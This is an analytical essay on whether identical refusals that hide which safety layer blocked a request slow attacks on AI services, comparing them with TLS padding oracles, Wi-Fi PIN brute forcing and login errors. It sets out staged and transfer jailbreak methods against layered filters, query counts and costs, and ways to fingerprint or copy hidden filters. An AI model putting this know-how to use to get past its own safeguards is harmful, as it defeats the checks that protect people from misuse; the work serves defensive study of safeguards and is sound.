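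Recovering one block this way took about 2²³ connections, or 8.4 million, from a machine on the same local network. The researchers estimated that the attack would need far fewer connections, about 8,000 per byte of a login cookie, if malicious code in the victim's browser opened them. They didn't consider the attack a significant danger to ordinary TLS users in that form, but it was fully practical against DTLS, a related protocol that can tolerate errors without ending the connection.

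Adding random delays to the replies was "surprisingly ineffective", because attackers can average them out over many measurements. AlFardan and Paterson therefore wrote a procedure that did the same amount of work for every message of a given size. It reduced one timing difference in OpenSSL from about 2.5 microseconds to 0.32.

OpenSSL's repair needed about 500 lines of new code. Adam Langley, who worked on it, describes it in ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013). An early version took 18,020 processor cycles to reject one kind of message and 18,004 to reject another. Langley traced the 16-cycle difference to a single division, which Intel's processors perform faster on small numbers than on large ones.

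The repair also introduced a new flaw. *Curious padding oracle in OpenSSL* (2016) describes a tool that sends a server many kinds of invalid padding and checks whether it returns the same alert every time. The newest version of OpenSSL at the time failed this test.

### Checking the message before reading it

Bleichenbacher, Vaudenay and Canvel's group had all recommended the more basic change of checking that a message is genuine before examining its format. Authenticated encryption does this. The sender's software produces a tag that covers the whole encrypted message, and the receiver discards the message if the tag is wrong. An attacker without the key can't produce a correct tag, so altered messages all fail the same check. The server never examines their padding, so it has no separate padding error to hide.

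TLS 1.3, which Rescorla (2018) specified in *RFC 8446*, made this the only option. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), a minor revision of that specification, lists the changes from TLS 1.2. TLS 1.3 dropped the RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher attacked, and all the remaining encryption algorithms are authenticated. The developers of rustls, a newer TLS library, never included the old CBC methods, partly because the repairs were so complex.

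Twenty years passed between Bleichenbacher's paper and TLS 1.3, mainly because clients and servers had to stay compatible. Authenticated encryption had been available since TLS 1.2, but in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported that version. Until the others upgraded, they had to rely on making the errors look the same.

### Login errors and their cost to users

Hiding the difference between two padding errors barely affected ordinary users. Login pages also give deliberately vague errors, and users do notice those.

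If a website replies "no such account" to an unknown email address and "wrong password" to a known one, an attacker can test a long list of addresses to find out who has an account. The attacker can then try stolen passwords on those accounts only. On a dating site or a clinic's website, having an account may be sensitive. Many websites therefore say only that the email address or password is incorrect.

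The more specific error would save trouble for someone who has three email addresses and has forgotten which one she signed up with. She can't tell from the vague message that she is using the wrong address, so she tries every password she can remember. Then she requests a password reset. The website displays a notice that it has sent a link if the address belongs to an account, so she waits for an email that never comes.

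Login pages have the same kinds of leaks as TLS. A website that checks the password only when the account exists may respond faster to an unknown address. The usual fix is to run the same calculation on a dummy password. Sign-up pages can also reveal that an account exists by displaying a message that the address is already in use.

A website that shows everyone the same message on the page can still help users by emailing an explanation to the address they entered, such as "You tried to reset your password, but you don't have an account with us." This tells the owner of the address what went wrong without telling an attacker who can't read the mailbox. An AI service has no such channel by default, because the person who sent the blocked request would also receive the explanation.

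### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The comparison holds best for how information leaks. In both cases, a message goes through several checks in a row, and someone who knows which check failed can work on one at a time. Giving every failure the same error message was not enough in TLS, because attackers used response times and could have used log files to tell failures apart. An AI service also has response times and logs, such as the token counts in Anthropic's usage records.

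Padding errors and AI refusals differ in who triggers them. Software adds the padding, so people using a normal browser almost never cause a padding error, and could do nothing about one if they did. A vague alert therefore mostly inconveniences engineers looking for bugs. AI filters, however, often block harmless requests, and the sender can usually do something about it, such as rephrasing the question. In this respect a uniform refusal is closer to a vague login error.

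Honest users rarely cause padding errors, so TLS could also end the connection after every one. That rule made attacks much harder. Under WTLS, an attacker could decrypt a whole message over one connection, whereas Lucky Thirteen required millions of connections for a single block of TLS traffic. An AI service that closed an account after one blocked request would lose honest users, such as someone who asked which cleaning products not to mix. It can restrict accounts that get blocked repeatedly, but it has to allow for mistakes by honest users and by its own safeguards.

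A bigger difference is that the server in Vaudenay's attack never sends the attacker the password, even when the attack succeeds. The attacker learns about it only from the difference between two failures, so making the failures truly identical would stop the attack completely. AlFardan and Paterson note that Paterson and two colleagues proved in 2011 that TLS's method was secure if an attacker couldn't tell why decryption failed. Lucky Thirteen worked because real servers didn't meet that condition.

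An attack on an AI system aims to get a harmful answer, which the attacker sees if the attack succeeds. Even perfectly uniform refusals therefore can't hide whether a request got past all the layers. They could slow the attacker's search, perhaps greatly, but they couldn't rule out success the way identical errors could in TLS.

Feedback from AI safeguards is also less precise. Each padding error rules out one value of a byte, so Vaudenay could calculate that a block takes about 1,024 guesses. A refusal from an input filter rules out one wording of a request and gives only weak evidence about whether similar wordings would be blocked. No formula gives the number of attempts an attacker will need, with or without knowing which layer refused the request, so the value of that knowledge can only be measured by experiment.

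AI developers also have no equivalent of authenticated encryption, which gives a server an exact test because each genuine message carries a tag that an attacker can't forge. Harmless requests carry no such tag, and an attacker can make a harmful request look just like a student's homework question. Designers can at least reduce the number of separate checks. Anthropic's newer system already combines two classifier scores into one decision, so a user can't tell which score caused a block. But the model can still refuse in its own words, and the combined classifier still makes mistakes. For now, uniform refusals would put AI services in the same position as TLS between 2001 and 2018, hiding differences between checks that attackers can still probe.

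### Is a uniform refusal security through obscurity?

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a system must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, because its users can easily change it. Engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, and they criticize systems that rely on a secret design as "security through obscurity."

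A uniform refusal doesn't have to break this rule. A provider could publish a full description of its three layers and announce that all blocks look the same, keeping secret only which layer stopped a particular request. TLS took this approach, and anyone could read in the standard that both errors produced the same alert. By contrast, the safeguards that Anthropic hid in Claude Fable 5 were meant to work without users knowing they existed, which is much closer to what Kerckhoffs warned against.

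The key is the harder part of Kerckhoffs's principle to apply to AI. A key is random, so an attacker who learns one learns nothing about another, and replacing it is quick. The closest thing in an AI filter is the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows. Every reply reveals a little about that boundary, and moving it means adjusting thresholds or retraining the filter. Filters trained for the same purpose also tend to make similar mistakes, which is one reason transfer attacks can work. A uniform refusal may therefore be a legitimate way to hide information and still protect something much weaker than a key.

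Developers can apply the principle by testing their safeguards against attackers who know which layer blocked each request. If the safeguards hold up, uniform refusals add a further obstacle, and a timing difference that reveals the layer does little harm. If the safeguards fail, as they did on most harmful requests in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, the service depends on keeping the layer secret. TLS engineers repeatedly failed to keep a similar secret, even though they had only two errors to make indistinguishable and a public standard to follow.

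## Why does knowing which layer fired make an attack cheaper?

Many home routers support Wi-Fi Protected Setup, which lets people join a network by typing an eight-digit PIN instead of a long password. Anyone who knows the router's PIN can retrieve the network password. The last digit is a checksum calculated from the other seven, so there are 10 million possible PINs. At 1.3 seconds per attempt, trying them all would take about 150 days.

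Viehböck (2011) showed in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* that an attacker can find a router's PIN in at most 11,000 attempts, which takes less than four hours. The router checks the PIN in two halves, and it checks the second only if the first is correct. An attacker can therefore find the first four digits in up to 10,000 attempts, and then the three remaining unknown digits in up to 1,000 more. As in the padding attack on TLS, the possibilities for each part add up instead of multiplying.

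The router sends the same rejection message for both halves, but the attacker can tell which half the router rejected because one rejection arrives earlier in the exchange than the other.

The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), cited reports that many routers didn't limit failed attempts either. The center knew of no practical solution and suggested disabling the feature. Viehböck proposed making routers stop accepting PINs for a time after repeated failures. With an hour's lockout after every five failures, the attack could take up to 92 days, although he thought a determined attacker might still succeed. If the router also didn't reveal whether the first half of the PIN was correct, the attack could take more than 200 years.

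### Adding and multiplying

The economist Herbert Simon described the same effect decades earlier in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 500, because the burglar can hear when a dial is right and that dial "does not need to be touched again" while the others are set.

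The safeguard layers of an AI service resemble such dials if both conditions hold. Suppose a random attempt gets past the input filter with probability *p*₁, past the model's refusal training with probability *p*₂ and past the output filter with probability *p*₃, and that the three are independent. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt can solve one layer, keep the solution and move on to the next. This takes about

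1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + 1/*p*₃

attempts. An attacker who can't tell the layers apart learns only whether an attempt got past all three, so the search takes

1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃)

attempts. If each probability is 1 in 100, the attacker needs about 300 attempts in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second. If the service closed an account after 50 blocks, the first attacker would use up 6 accounts and the second 20,000.

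These figures and the other estimates below come from a simple model, not from measurements of a real service. Real attackers don't guess at random, and the true probabilities depend on the request and the attacker's skill.

The gap also depends on how strong the layers are and how evenly the protection is spread among them. If each layer let through half of all attempts, the attacker would need only a handful either way. Suppose instead that two layers each let through 1 attempt in 10 and the third lets through 1 in 10,000. The blind search still takes a million attempts, but solving the layers separately takes about 10,020, nearly all of them on the third layer. Hiding which layer fired then makes the attack about 100 times as long, compared with more than 3,000 times when the layers were equal.

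### How much one reply reveals

Information theory gives another way to see the difference. It measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the answer is yes with probability *p*, learning it provides on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This quantity is called binary entropy. When 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, a reply provides about 0.08 bits. When 1 in a million succeeds, it provides about 0.00002 bits, because the attacker could have predicted the refusal almost with certainty.

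In the example with three equal layers, a reply that names the blocking layer provides about 0.082 bits of information. Nearly all of this concerns the input filter, which stops 99 of every 100 random attempts. A uniform refusal provides 0.00002 bits, almost 4,000 times less.

Dividing the bits an attacker needs by the bits each reply provides gives an estimate of the number of attempts. Picking out one option in 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. At 0.08 bits per reply, that is about 80 replies per layer, or 250 for all three. Picking out one combination in a million takes about 20 bits, or roughly a million replies at 0.00002 bits each. The estimate is only approximate because replies become more informative as the attacker rules out options, but it is about the same as the result of counting attempts.

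Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that attacks on language models took fewer queries when each reply revealed more. They tested seven models with attacks that included jailbreaks and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The attacks took about a thousand queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and a few dozen with the model's written reasoning.

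For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of queries they needed. Attacks that didn't use the replies showed no such pattern, so hiding information should make little difference to someone who just works through a prepared list of prompts.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a minimum number of queries, log₂(1/ε)/*I*, where *I* is the information per reply in bits and ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept. The formula can't hold in every case, because a single query would be enough for any ε if the reply settled the question with certainty. The relationship they measured is more useful here, although they didn't test replies that name the blocking layer.

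### A layer the attacker can already pass

The estimates of 300 and 1,000,000 attempts assume that the attacker starts with no way past any layer. Suppose the attacker has already found a reliable way past the input filter, perhaps by practicing on a similar filter that the company sells separately. Solving the remaining two layers one at a time takes about 200 attempts, and solving them together takes 10,000, so hiding which layer fired still makes the attack 50 times as long.

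Uniform refusals don't help if the attacker can already pass two of the three layers. Every block must then come from the third, so the attacker knows which layer acted even if all the refusals look the same. The search takes about 100 attempts with or without uniform refusals.

McKenzie and colleagues attacked the model's refusal training with an existing method that doesn't learn from replies. They needed to know which layer had blocked a request only when attacking the two filters, so their experiment was closer to the two-layer case than to the three-layer one.

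A layer that hardly ever blocks anything has the same effect as one the attacker has already learned to get past. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards on a small open model. Five of the seven could block a prompt. Against prompts written by an automated attack, one classifier blocked 96% and the other four blocked none. An attacker facing those five would gain almost nothing from learning which one had acted, because the same one did all the blocking.

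A layer's strength also depends on the attack. A filter for improbable text was one of the four layers that blocked nothing, but it stopped every prompt from a different attack that added a string of odd characters. The stack has at least two working layers against attackers who use that method, and hiding which layer blocked a request could slow those attackers down.

### When an early block hides the later layers

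Simon's burglar can set the dials in any order, but an attacker on an AI service usually can't choose the order in which to solve the layers. McKenzie and colleagues point out that when the input filter blocks a request, the attacker doesn't learn whether it would have passed the later layers. In the model, only 1 random attempt in 10,000 reaches the output filter, so the attacker has to solve the layers from front to back.

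This order doesn't add any attempts if each solution works every time. The attacker uses 100 attempts to get past the input filter, and after that every attempt reaches the model. But the order does prevent the attacker from working on all three layers at once, as someone with separate access to each component could.

The attack takes more attempts if the early solutions are unreliable. Suppose a solution to one layer keeps working only half the time when the attacker changes the rest of the request. Finding the first solution still takes 100 attempts. Half of the later attempts fail at the input filter, so the second layer takes 200. Only a quarter reach the output filter, so the third takes 400. The total is 700 attempts instead of 300, still far fewer than a million.

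### Solutions that interfere with each other

Parts of a text request can affect each other, unlike Simon's dials, whose correct settings don't affect each other, or the first half of a Wi-Fi PIN, which stays correct whatever the second half is. A change that gets a request past a filter may also distract the model, which then gives a poor answer or drifts off topic.

McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested four combinations of solutions that had each worked against a single filter. Some combinations worked much better than others. Against a model with no filters, the combined attack did worse than the method for attacking the model alone. The team had solved each component without fully considering the effect on the others, and suggests that future versions could consider these effects.

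Suppose that in the model, only 1 in 10 sets of three solutions, one for each layer, works when combined. An attacker who starts again after each failure would need about 3,000 attempts on average. An attacker who instead collects three solutions for each layer would need about 900 attempts, and could then try the 27 possible combinations, two or three of which should work.

Knowing which layer fired stops being useful only when interference is severe. If just 3 sets in 10,000 worked, an attacker who started again each time would need about a million attempts, the same as in a blind search. The measured results in the next section show that interference was far less severe in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment.

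### Layers that fail together

Attacking the layers one at a time takes more attempts when the solution to one layer works only some of the time or interferes with the solution to another. A blind search takes fewer attempts when the layers are correlated, because an input that fools one filter is then likely to fool the next, and the attacker can get past both without knowing which one blocked the earlier attempts.

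For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the probability of passing both as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The table applies this formula to two layers that each let through 1 attempt in 100. An attacker who solves them separately needs at most about 200 attempts.

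| Correlation | Chance of passing both | Attempts in a blind search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | about 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | about 920 |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | about 250 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in a test, halves the length of the blind search. At 0.4, hiding which layer fired helps the defender very little.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how correlated safeguards' errors are, using checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both judges missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4%. The patterns and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the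 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

As a rough illustration, these miss rates can stand in for the probabilities in the model. Getting past the two judges would take about 19 attempts whether the attacker worked on them separately or blindly, so hiding which judge acted would gain nothing. Getting past the text patterns and a judge would take about 17 attempts separately but about 80 blindly, so hiding which layer acted would make the attack almost five times as long.

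By Yang's measure, two judges provided as much protection as 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while text patterns combined with a judge provided 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. But Yang didn't test attackers who adapt, and anyone who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them. The patterns missed about 53% of dangerous actions in a collection from outside their usual subject area.

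An AI service's input and output filters may be less correlated than Yang's judges, even if both are language models, because one reads the request and the other reads the answer. Assuming that the filters are fully independent is still risky. Alotaibi and Ahmed used tests of each safeguard alone to estimate how often attacks would get through the whole stack. In every comparison with enough data to tell, attacks on the stack succeeded more often than estimated.

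Part of the measured correlation arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for this, the correlation among pairs that didn't include the strongest classifier fell by 71%. Yang estimates that request difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on the method.

This matters because an attacker often wants one particular answer. Suppose an easy request gets past each of two layers half the time, and a hard one gets past each 1 time in 100. A test that mixes the two equally would show the layers failing together almost twice as often as independence predicts. But if the layers fail independently on the hard request, each blind attempt at it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. Hiding the layer can therefore protect the hardest requests much better than the average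 correlation suggests, though an attacker who would accept any harmful answer can start with the easy ones.

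## How much difference has this knowledge made in experiments?

Nobody appears to have measured directly how much uniform refusals slow attackers. McKenzie and colleagues reported the closest figures, a 71% success rate for an attack with the blocking layer visible and 33% for one prepared on a substitute system. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so the 38-point gap doesn't measure the effect of hiding the layer. Later experiments have tested related questions, such as whether explaining a block helps an attacker and whether a bare yes or no is enough to defeat a strong filter.

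### Filters that stopped every existing attack

McKenzie and colleagues built their pipeline from models that anyone can download. They protected Qwen3-14B and tried six smaller models as filters, four of which were purpose-built for safety filtering. The best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, which they gave a written instruction and a few worked examples. All six pipelines refused 15% of harmless requests, so no filter could score better just by blocking more requests overall.

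The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a collection of requests for help causing harm with weapons. The team chose it because the requests have no plausible innocent use. Another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it didn't refuse and got full marks for being both specific and convincing.

The team first tried three existing attacks, none of which adapts to the replies. The attacks succeeded on 62%, 99% and 100% of the ClearHarm requests against the model without filters, but all three scored 0% against the pipeline with Gemma 2 filters. The other five pipelines did worse, with the best existing attack on each succeeding on between 9% and 100% of requests. Uniform refusals would do little to protect the weakest of these pipelines, because an attacker can get past them without learning anything from the replies.

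Even against the Gemma 2 pipeline, the best existing attack succeeded 12% of the time on StrongREJECT, a broader collection that includes many requests with both harmless and harmful uses.

McKenzie and colleagues then designed a staged attack called STACK. They could see only whether each attempt was blocked and by which layer. They searched for a way past each filter in turn, then combined these with one of the three existing attacks to overcome the model's own refusals. STACK succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, counting a request as answered if any of 40 attempts worked. The same existing attack had succeeded on 99% of requests when there were no filters, so the filters still gave some protection.

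The team ran only four combinations from start to finish, and the best reached a 71% success rate. The solutions therefore interfered with each other far too little to make layer information useless. When the team repeated the experiment with other models and with StrongREJECT, the best of four combinations succeeded on more than 30% of requests in every case.

The jump from 0% to 71% doesn't measure the value of knowing which layer blocked a request either. The three existing attacks weren't designed to get past separate filters, so STACK had a better method as well as more feedback.

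### Why 71% and 33% are hard to compare

The transfer attack was meant to represent an attacker who faces uniform refusals. This attacker can't tell which layer blocked a request, but can build a similar pipeline, practise on it with everything visible, and then try the resulting attacks on the real one. The team's substitute pipeline used a different model for its filters and a much simpler instruction than the real pipeline did.

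| | Blocking layer visible | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the team developed the attack | On the target pipeline | On a substitute with simpler filters |
| Feedback from the filters | Pass or block | Exact scores |
| Searches | 20 on the input filter, 60 on the output filter | 10 on each filter |
| Computing | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| How the team chose the best candidates | Mainly by success rate on the target pipeline | By testing them on the target's individual filters |
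| Success on ClearHarm | 71% | 33% |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by an H100, a chip widely used for AI. The first attack used 34 times as much computing as the second. Neither figure includes the considerable computing used to find settings that worked. Exact scores made each step of the transfer search more informative, so the search needed fewer steps. But an attacker with $1,000 could still have run many more searches or practised on several substitutes.

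An attack's method can greatly affect its success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two automated attacks on the same safety classifier. One succeeded on 3% of requests, while the other succeeded on 19% with about a thirtieth of the search budget. A gap of 38 points between two different attacks could therefore have many causes.

The transfer attack also had an advantage that uniform refusals would remove. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's filters one at a time. This is separable access, which the 71% attack didn't have. They point out that an attacker could instead test pairs of candidates on the whole pipeline. With 10 candidates for each filter, giving each of the 100 pairs 40 attempts at one harmful request would take 4,000 queries, so an attacker could probably manage without separable access.

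An attacker could do better than 33% against uniform refusals. Knowing the layer mattered most in STACK's search for a way past the input filter. An attempt that succeeded there could still be blocked later, and without knowing the layer, the attacker would have seen only another failure. The search against the output filter took 436 of the 507 GPU-hours, and it counted a block by either filter as the same failure. An attacker who had already found a way past the input filter on a substitute could therefore do much of the remaining work on the real service, even if all its refusals looked the same. Refusals by the model itself would make the feedback less reliable. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this mixed strategy.

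On some services, though, the transfer attack would do worse than 33%. The output filter in the experiment checked the answer only once it was complete, and McKenzie and colleagues say their transfer attack wouldn't work against a filter that checks the answer as the model produces it, as Anthropic's does.

Computing time also doesn't reflect the number of queries, which matters more to an attacker whose account the provider can close. The reported settings suggest that STACK's search against the input filter alone took roughly 5 million queries to the target. Once the team had chosen its candidates, the transfer attack needed only 40 queries per harmful request. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed might prefer the transfer attack even if the service revealed which layer blocked each request.

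The pipeline was a small-scale stand-in for a commercial one, with smaller filters and less specialised training. McKenzie and colleagues also found that two deployed systems, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leaked which layer had blocked a request. Anthropic and OpenAI patched some of the weaknesses the team reported.

### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of uniform refusals, researchers would need to vary only what attackers can see. They could give every attacker the same pipeline, harmful requests and number of queries. One group would learn which layer blocked each attempt. A second would get refusals with the same wording, format and timing, whichever layer blocked the request. A third could get refusals with the same wording but different response times, which would show how much of the benefit remains when refusals are only partly uniform.

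The attackers would have to know which group they were in and be free to change their strategy. Otherwise the experiment would run an attack designed around layer information without that information. That attack would probably fail, but a real attacker would switch to another method, such as practising on a substitute.

The researchers would also need to count queries as well as successes. In the simple model, uniform refusals make an attack take more queries, so two groups might both reach a 71% success rate even though one needed a hundred times as many queries. If the experiment stopped too early, this delay would look like complete protection. Each condition would also need many runs, because the uneven results of the four STACK combinations suggest that luck plays a large part.

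No published study seems to have compared attackers who know which safeguard blocked them with attackers who don't. Alotaibi and Ahmed, for example, designed their attacks with knowledge of the safeguards, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but can't show how much hiding information helps.

### A fixed message compared with an explanation

The closest controlled comparison involves AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as changing a bank payment. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) placed a safeguard between an agent and its tools. Another language model approved or rejected each action, and the agent received a message with each rejection. The attacker could read these messages and tamper with what the agent read next.

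One version of the safeguard sent the same fixed message after every rejection. Another explained each rejection, following written rules about what not to reveal. Both versions used the same underlying model and were tested with the same agent and tasks. The attacker succeeded in 95% of the 474 scenarios without any safeguard, 30.3% with the fixed message and 39.3% with explanations. That is about 43 more successful attacks with explanations than with the fixed message.

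Explaining refusals also helped legitimate users very little in this version. While under attack, the agent completed 60.1% of its proper tasks with explanations and 58.6% with the fixed message.

Some of the 9 points may not come from what the attacker learned. The safeguard makes its decision and writes its message in a single step, so asking it for an explanation could change which actions it rejects. On a second set of tests, in which the attacks were fixed in advance, the success rate still rose from 1.2% to 2.7%. The explanation can't have informed those attackers, although it may have changed what the agent did next.

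A second comparison in the same paper avoids part of this problem. Man and colleagues first trained the safeguard's instructions against an attacker that read every message. They then ran the trained safeguard twice with the same decision rules, once with its own messages and once with the fixed message. The attacker succeeded in 22.1% of scenarios with the safeguard's own messages and 22.6% with the fixed one. So an explanation doesn't necessarily help the attacker, and its effect depends on what the explanation reveals.

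In both comparisons the messages came from one safeguard, and the attacker always knew when that safeguard had rejected an action. The researchers varied the explanation, whereas a uniform refusal hides which layer blocked the request. Naming the layer might add less than 9 points, because an explanation can contain much more than a layer's name, such as the condition an action must meet to be approved. But a staged attack needs to know the layer and can do without an explanation, so the 9-point figure may not carry over to a chat service with three layers.

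### One yes or no per query

An attacker can also succeed with very little feedback. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, developed an automated attack whose only feedback is whether a classifier flagged each query. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used it against the filters that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 from biological misuse in November 2025.

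The attack on Claude's filters took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. The one on GPT-5's input filter took about 800,000 queries and cost $210. Both attacks also worked on harmful questions that the team hadn't used while developing them. People had previously spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, and found only one method that worked on all the test questions.

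These costs leave out the months of research the institute needed to find a way to keep the replies informative even when a classifier blocks nearly everything. The institute withheld some details to limit misuse. The providers had also exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. They would probably have banned an ordinary account for so many flagged requests well before the attack was finished.

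The experiment didn't test uniform refusals, because Davies and colleagues isolated the classifiers by using a known method to get past each model's own refusals. An attacker who can already pass every other layer knows that the remaining layer blocked the request, even if all refusals look the same.

For Claude, the one bit was whether the reply was a refusal, which didn't show whether the question or the answer had been blocked. Hiding the difference between the input and output filters would therefore probably not have stopped this attack. Hiding whether a filter or the model had refused might have slowed it. If the known method worked only some of the time, some refusals would have come from the model, and they would have been counted in the search as evidence about the filter. Nobody knows how many queries that would have added. The institute could find out by repeating the attack with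 refusals it can't tell apart, and the queries in the original attack cost only a few hundred dollars.

### Recognising and copying a hidden filter

A provider may reveal which layer acted even without announcing it. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) compared the web status codes, wording and response times of replies to harmless and malicious requests. The differences let them tell filter blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, and 100% is perfect.

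The study covered 162 combinations of filter, blocking format and model, and the method needed only 40 prompts to profile each one. *Behind the Refusal* (2026), an article by Mindgard, the security company that ran the study with Lancaster University, reports that status codes and wording were the most reliable signals. Response times helped but also caused false alarms, because a model may simply give a shorter answer to a malicious request. Some systems returned an ordinary success code with a generic apology, but the repeated wording could still reveal the filter. Refusals that the model wrote afresh each time would remove that clue, so the study shows how easily attackers can identify filters from today's formats, but not whether they could do so from a carefully built uniform refusal.

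Outsiders can sometimes work out which filter a service uses. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, tested systems that might contain one of four publicly available filters and identified the input filter every time. An attacker who knows the filter can download it and practise on the copy, with full access to its scores. The researchers' method requires a copy of the suspected filter, so it wouldn't identify one that a company keeps private, unless it was adapted from a public one.

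Attackers may also be able to imitate a private filter. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, trained a substitute on the replies of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. It matched the services' rules at a rate above 0.92 and cost less than $85 in queries. This suggests that an attacker who can't see the layers can cheaply make the practice target that the transfer attack depends on. The match rate doesn't measure how many attacks developed on the copy would work on the original.

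### When hiding a signal makes a weak safeguard look strong

In 2018, image recognition researchers learned that hiding a signal from attackers can mislead the people who test a defence. An image classifier can mistake a cat for a truck after someone slightly changes the image's pixels. To find such changes, attackers often calculate the gradient, which shows how the classifier's score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Several research groups had proposed defences that resisted these attacks well.

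Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that many of the defences had only made the gradient useless. The classifiers still made the same kinds of mistakes, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. The researchers called this "obfuscated gradients". Seven of nine defences accepted at one major conference that year relied on it. New attacks that worked around it defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part.

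Uniform refusals could mislead testers in the same way. Suppose a provider makes all its refusals identical, then hires a team to attack the service for two weeks. The team tries a staged attack but fails because it can't tell the layers apart. The provider might conclude that its filters are strong, when they are as weak as before and would fail against someone with more time or a good substitute. This is another reason, besides Kerckhoffs's principle, to let testers see which layer blocked each attempt.

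Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how much information a total count of refusals can leave out. They placed safety filters in front of several models and recorded whether the filter or the model had stopped each harmful request. This took no extra work because they ran the systems themselves and knew the exact text that the filter returned.

With one filter, they found three very different results:

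- When the requests arrived through a channel that the filter couldn't read, it blocked none of them. Every refusal came from the model.
- When the filter read disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals.
- When the test gave the filter the plain request behind the disguise, it produced 99% of the refusals. A filter in real use never gets this help.

A paper that reported only how often the whole system refused would describe all three cases in the same way.

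In another test, two systems looked almost equally safe from outside. One refused 100 of 100 harmful requests and the other refused 91. The first system's filter had blocked 99 of them. The second system's filter couldn't read the channel through which the requests arrived, so it blocked none, and the model behind it made all 91 refusals.

The difference became obvious when the researchers put the same kinds of filter in front of a model that rarely refused. Without a filter, harmful requests succeeded 60% of the time. The filter that could read the channel reduced this to 2%, while two that couldn't left it at 59% and 61%. Someone who relied on the earlier refusal counts could have replaced the model and unknowingly removed nearly all the protection.

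Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers have to work to recover the split between filter blocks and model refusals, while evaluators can get it directly but usually don't publish it. A provider could send identical refusals to the public and still give its testers a record of which layer acted. The testers could run each attack twice, once with the record and once without. The first run would show how strong the safeguards are, and the second would show how much protection the uniform refusals add.

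## What would it take to make all blocks look the same?

A provider can test its refusals with a guessing game. A tester takes a request and flips a coin to decide whether the input filter or the output filter blocks it. An observer sees the request and everything about the reply, including when it arrived and what it cost, and guesses which filter acted. If the refusals are uniform, the observer's guesses will be no better than chance.

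Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, use a coin-flip game like this to define timing attacks on language models. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, measure the observer's success as an advantage ε, where the observer is right with probability (1 + ε)/2. An advantage of 0 means the observer is only guessing, and 1 means the observer is always right. An observer who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

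Sun and Xiao wanted to hide whether someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same opening. A fast reply can reveal this because AI services save time by storing their work on a prompt's opening and reusing it. Sun and Xiao compare each request with a hypothetical case in which the service receives the same request but has no stored work to reuse. A test of refusals should also keep the request the same and change only which layer blocks it. Otherwise the observer could guess "input filter" whenever a request was blatantly harmful, without learning anything from the reply.

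A provider can force either filter to block a request. To include model refusals, it could use requests that the model only sometimes refuses. The two filters and the model form three pairs to test.

Even a small advantage matters, because an attacker can repeat a request. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used response times to tell whether a system had reused a stored answer. They were right 81.4% of the time after one trial and 95.4% after five. Sun and Xiao prove that the combined advantage is at most the sum of the individual limits if the measurements don't affect each other. A limit of 0.01 per reply therefore guarantees very little against an attacker who can time 100 replies.

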